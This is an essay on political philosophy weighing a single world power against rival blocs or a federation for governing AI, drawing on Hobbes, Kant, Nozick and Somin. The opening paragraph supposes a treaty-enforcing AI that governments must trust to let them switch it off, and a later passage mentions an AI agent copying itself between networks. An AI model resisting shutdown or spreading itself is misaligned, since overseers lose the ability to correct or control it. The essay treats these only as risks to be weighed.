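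An AI with the power to enforce the treaty would also need some protection from the governments it was supposed to restrain. If either government could switch it off, the treaty would last only as long as both wanted it. If they could switch it off only by acting together, neither could escape the treaty alone, but they would have to trust the AI to let them switch it off. If nobody could switch it off, it would be the final arbiter for both countries, and by Nozick's definition their federation would have created a dominant protective agency.

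## Is a divided or federated order better than a single power?

A single power would be better at preventing wars between states and at stopping a dangerous AI project anywhere, while a divided order would do more to limit the harm that one bad government could cause. Most of the arguments are centuries older than AI, but several rest on facts that AI could change, such as a ruler's need for loyal soldiers.

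### Hobbes on kings and their subjects

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a common power strong enough to keep them all in awe. He began from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with help from others. When two people want the same thing, each has some hope of getting it and some reason to fear the other, so the safest course is to strike first. Hobbes called this a state of war even when nobody was fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody will farm or build if others may take the results. People can escape by giving up their right to do as they like, provided that others do the same, but somebody has to enforce the bargain because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word".

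Hobbes's argument for a ruler over individuals seems to call for a ruler over kings too. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he wrote that kings behave like "gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But he thought their hostility caused less misery than hostility between individuals, because each king protects his subjects' work. A farmer can usually bring in the harvest while two kings threaten each other.

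Jean-Jacques Rousseau took the opposite view a century later. By forming states, he wrote, people had prevented private wars "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, 2006). The Second World War killed more than 50 million people, but that was about 2 per cent of the world's population, and most of the survivors still had a government that kept some order. Hobbes's remark remained true for them, though not for people whose country an invader had destroyed.

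Nuclear weapons are a more serious problem for it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that they make states as vulnerable as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature. Another political scientist, Alexander Wendt, used this argument to predict that a world state was inevitable. Deudney now rejects a world state as impractical and prefers arrangements in which states restrain one another without a ruler above them.

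An AI accident could harm people whose government is not in any conflict. Soldiers at a border can't keep out a virus designed with AI, or an AI agent that copies itself between networks. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes made the sovereign responsible for the people's safety, including their "contentments of life". No state can secure this alone if a mistake in any other state could kill its citizens. Hobbes's reasoning therefore supports a common power over the weapons and projects that threaten everyone, but gives much less support to one over theft, contracts or schools, where separate states can still protect their own people.

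### Kant's league and its missing force

Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), agreed with Hobbes that independent states live in a condition of war, because each is a standing threat to the others. He proposed a federation of free states whose members would keep the peace and protect one another's freedom without submitting to common laws backed by force.

Kant had two reasons for stopping short of a world state. The first was that others have no right to force a state into a larger legal order, because it already has one of its own. Individuals in a state of nature, by contrast, have a duty to leave it and may make their neighbours do so too. The second, given in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, was that laws lose strength as a government's territory grows. Kant preferred even a world of hostile states to a universal monarchy, which he thought would become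 a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

Kant's claim that a world monarchy would be too large to govern was reasonable when orders travelled by horse and ship. A government can now send an order anywhere in a second, and AI could let it watch far more people than its officials can. This weakens his prediction of anarchy but gives more reason for his fear of despotism, since the monarch's subjects could no longer expect the regime to collapse because of its size.

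Kant conceded that reason favours a world republic, and he proposed a league of states only because states refuse to give up their independence. He called the league a "negative surrogate" and thought hostility would always be in danger of breaking out again. Scholars still dispute how far he favoured a world state. *International Right and Kant’s World-Federation* argues that he was not ultimately committed to one with coercive powers.

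The league has no force behind it, so it depends on its members' reluctance to fight. Kant expected this reluctance to come from trade and from republican government, because citizens who must fight and pay for a war will be slow to approve one. AI could weaken the effect of republican government. If autonomous weapons do the fighting and largely automated industries pay for them, a limited war burdens voters much less. Voters would still lose everything in a nuclear war, so Kant's argument holds best for the most destructive wars. The argument also assumes that both sides are republics, with representative government and a legislature separate from the executive, and China does not meet that description.

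### The right to leave

Under a single power, nobody can escape by moving. The historian Edward Gibbon wrote in 1776 that for the Roman emperor's victims, resistance was fatal and "it was impossible to fly". Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman* reprints the passage. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that people choose more carefully when they move than when they vote. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, but a person who moves to another country decides which government to live under. States that want workers and investment therefore have a reason to govern better.

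This protection depends on how good life would be elsewhere and how much people would lose by moving there. In the table, a higher number means a better life, and people leave when the number for life abroad, minus the loss from moving, is higher than the number for life at home.

| Border and neighbour | Life in the other territory | Cost of leaving | How bad life at home can get before people leave |
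|---|---|---|---|
| Open border, free neighbour | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Guarded border, free neighbour | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Open border, repressive neighbour | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Guarded border, repressive neighbour | 40 | 70 | No limit |

A guarded border or a repressive neighbour removes most of the protection that people get from being able to leave, and the two together remove all of it. Rulers who face competition can stop people from leaving instead of governing better. East Germany did this in Berlin in 1961, after roughly three million people had left for the West. Destination countries can close their borders too, and most rich countries admit only a small share of those who would like to come.

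Somin admits that a world government might make moving easier by abolishing national barriers, though he notes that many governments restrict movement inside their own borders. A lenient single power could therefore offer its subjects more choice of where to live than two closed blocs would, but only as long as the ruler allowed it.

A government can leave an AI bloc more easily than a person can leave a country, because it can buy its next chips or models from someone else. This gives the government some protection against its supplier, but it doesn't protect a dissident whom the government tracks with AI bought from either bloc.

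### Comparing two systems

People can also learn from another country without going there. Somin thinks the West's example played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that democracy in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged its spread in Latin America. Governments also copy one another's successes. A single world government would have no other government to copy, and none whose better results could embarrass it.

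Comparing two blocs, however, would teach people little about how to govern AI, because the blocs would also differ in history, wealth and geography, and nobody could be sure which difference had produced a better result. Comparing ten independent countries would be more useful. People also need honest news from abroad to make such comparisons, and a government could restrict it by controlling the AI systems its citizens use to learn about the world.

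If both blocs were repressive, people in each could compare their government only with another bad one. George Orwell feared this outcome in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945). In a passage that the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) quotes, he imagined "two or three monstrous super-states" dividing the world, each able to kill millions in seconds. Lawrence Freedman recalls that Orwell expected these slave empires to be "horribly stable".

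Rivalry might even cause the repression. Writing about Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for the Mises Institute, Rothbard argued that the three superpowers' permanent cold war was the key to their control over their own people. A government with a dangerous enemy can call its critics traitors and demand secrecy and sacrifice. A novel isn't evidence, but real governments have often used a foreign threat this way, and an AI race would give them a plausible one.

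The actual Cold War turned out differently. Western countries stayed much freer than their rivals, and one of the super-states collapsed, which the Los Angeles Times observes is a possibility Orwell's essay left out. So division need not produce two tyrannies. But the comparison between the blocs, which helped to end Soviet rule, depended on one of them being visibly better.

### One bad ruler at a time

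Separate governments should at least keep a single bad ruler from controlling everyone. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Over a century, the chance of dictatorship would be 63 per cent. Somin gives it as 37 per cent, which is actually the chance that the government stays democratic.

If two blocs of equal population each run the same risk independently, the chance that both become dictatorships within a century is 40 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a single government. But the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If dictatorships never end, an average of 63 per cent of humanity lives under one after a century, the same as with a single government.

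In this example, division makes a dictatorship over everyone less likely and a dictatorship over half the world more likely, without reducing the expected number of victims. This is an improvement only if the free half can help the other half, or if it is especially important that some people stay free. The risks in the two blocs may also not be independent. The same economic crisis could bring dictators to power in both, and each bloc could buy or copy the other's surveillance systems.

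### What a single power could prevent

Supporters of a single power argue that it would have no rival to race, so it could stop developing AI, or take an extra year over its tests, without falling behind anyone. The commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in AI models would turn into military domination as directly as people often assume. If he is right, rivals can safely slow down a little, and ending the race becomes a weaker reason for putting one power in charge.

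A single power would also have no equal to fight. The Italian poet Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that a monarch who owned everything would want nothing more, and could settle every quarrel between lesser kings. But rulers want obedience, glory and safety as well as land. The American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in expecting a world government to be either a despotism or a fragile empire whose regions would often fight civil wars for self-rule. A single power would replace wars between states with rebellions, which might be smaller but could still be terrible.

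The argument for a single power is most convincing when one mistake can harm everyone. If ten independent AI projects each have a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a global disaster, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18 per cent. An authority that closed nine of the projects would cut the yearly risk to 2 per cent. In a divided world, one government could keep a dangerous project going by refusing to close it.

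But the authority must also be willing to stop its own project. If it took a 20 per cent risk with the one remaining project, the world would be in slightly more danger than with all ten. Officials may take such a risk more readily if they know that no foreign government can stop or punish them.

All these benefits begin only after one power has won. Rousseau doubted that the princes of Europe could form even a federation without a revolution, and thought the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. A race to become the single power carries a similar danger, because rivals might attack before it ends, and that danger has to be weighed against the benefit of the later peace.

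### The risk of permanent misrule

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and comparison with freer countries weakened the Soviet bloc. Somin points out that a global dictatorship would face neither danger. Succession has been one of the few times when closed regimes change course, but he also cites Caplan's argument that new technology could extend rulers' lives and help them choose successors who share their ideology.

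Division helps most when a free bloc can help end its neighbour's dictatorship. In the earlier example, a world government becomes a permanent dictatorship after 100 years on average. With two blocs, and dictatorships still permanent, it takes 150 years on average until neither is free. If a free neighbour gives each dictatorship a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, the average rises to about 250 years. The example leaves out war between the blocs, which could destroy the free one, so it gives an upper estimate of the benefit of having two blocs.

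No empire has lasted forever, which is somewhat reassuring. In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, the doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt published an article on American and Chinese "AI empires" in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese summary, they argue that empires more often exhaust themselves by maintaining their territory than fall to outside challengers. A great power can usually afford only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare at home.

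A world government with no rivals would save much of the money that past empires spent on defence. AI might also end a ruler's dependence on soldiers, tax collectors and guards who could refuse an order or kill him. Every emperor so far has had this weakness, and Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest assumes it. If machines did the guarding and fighting, conspirators would have far fewer people to recruit, and the rough equality from which Hobbes began would disappear.

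Whether a single power is worth this risk depends on how likely a divided world is to destroy itself. Suppose a divided world has a 0.3 per cent chance each year of an irreversible catastrophe, or about 26 per cent over a century. Somin's world government, with its 63 per cent chance of dictatorship, would be the worse choice for anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is about as bad as such a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 2 per cent, or about 87 per cent over a century, the world government would be the better choice. Nobody can measure either risk well. But a war can end in a settlement and a country can recover from a bad government, so an arrangement that rules out recovery needs a very strong case.

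### What federation adds

A federation could keep separate governments while giving them a common way to deal with dangers that cross borders. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes splitting final authority by subject, so that a common body could make and enforce decisions in some areas while states kept final authority in others. For AI, the common body might control the largest training runs and leave schools, speech and ordinary uses of AI to each country. People could still compare countries and move between them, and no country could endanger the rest by racing to build more powerful AI.

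Somin thinks even this much central power is unnecessary, because a few large states can agree among themselves. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded without a world government. AI is similar in that only a few countries can build the most capable models. But a country that breaks the ozone treaty does damage roughly in proportion to what it emits, whereas one secret AI project might cause a disaster. An AI agreement would therefore need much stricter inspection.

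Somin's other objection is harder to answer. In the United States, Canada and Australia, central governments have tended to gain power over time, especially during crises. A federation that controlled AI would probably face crises often, and each would give it a reason to extend its authority from training runs to chips, then to software and perhaps to what people may publish. Members that kept their own armies and could leave together would have some defence against this, but the freedom to leave would also let them abandon the controls.

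Members may also collude against outsiders, as a network of protection agencies can. If the United States and China jointly banned everyone else from building advanced AI, they would stop dangerous projects but also preserve their own lead. The political philosopher James Bohman similarly thinks that democracies can dominate non-citizens, much as a gated community shuts out its neighbours. A limit that American and Chinese laboratories also had to obey would be much easier to defend than one that applied only to latecomers, and the same is true of a protection network's entry rules.

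Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as protection from other people's arbitrary power, wants weaker states to form blocs. Twenty middle-sized countries that bought chips together, or jointly controlled some of the equipment for making them, could demand a say in the rules. Unless their governments were accountable to their citizens, this would protect the governments better than the citizens, as leaving an AI bloc does.

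### Spheres that nobody chose

Nozick's dominant agency can claim legitimacy because it has only the rights that its clients gave it, and it grew as more individuals chose to hire it. Warren states the principle behind this, which is that a person's clear-headed and informed consent can justify what an institution does to that person. People in an American or Chinese sphere would not have hired either power, even if the two presidents had agreed on which countries belonged to whom.

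Nozick did not need everyone's consent, because some people in his story never join an agency. On another reading, which Warren describes and the philosopher Ralf Bader worked out, a state is justified today if it would have arisen from a state of nature without anyone doing wrong. Defending an AI sphere this way would require showing that its members would have ended up in it without conquest, colonial rule or threats, which nobody could show with any confidence for a real country.

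An agreement between two great powers takes away a decision that Nozick's clients keep. Anyone living near a rival agency's centre of power has to switch agencies or move, so a defender of such an agreement might answer that Nozick's clients were not very free either. But they still decide which to do, and in Nozick's story the local agency became strong by defending willing clients.

Kant would have rejected such an agreement. His second preliminary article forbids anyone to acquire an independent state by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people and not property. He also condemned European traders who had treated America and the Spice Islands as ownerless and "counted the inhabitants as nothing". Spain and Portugal had done the same in the treaty of Tordesillas. Two countries that traded influence over Kazakhstan for influence over Brazil would repeat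 this wrong, even if they kept the peace.

Each member government of the present AI blocs signed for itself, so the blocs are not spheres of this kind. Signing is better than being assigned to a bloc, but if people cannot remove their government, its signature is poor evidence of what they want. Consent also means less when the alternatives are bad. According to Huxiu, Ferguson and his co-authors think the two powers can make other countries dependent on them without forming alliances or using force.

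In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an essay for *Time*, Aditya Vashistha (2026) complains that people outside the United States and China, who make up nearly four fifths of the world's population, have "little say" in building, testing and governing AI. A follower of Nozick could reply that customers have no right to vote on a company's decisions. Car buyers, for example, do not get to design the cars, and they are not wronged if they dislike every car on sale.

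That reply is fair for a product's features, but not for its dangers. Nozick allowed people to stop others from exposing them to serious risks, as long as they compensated the people they stopped. A country that buys an AI model has at least made an agreement with the seller. But if a laboratory's mistake could kill people in Kenya, they bear that risk whether or not Kenya has bought anything, and nobody has asked for their consent or offered them compensation.
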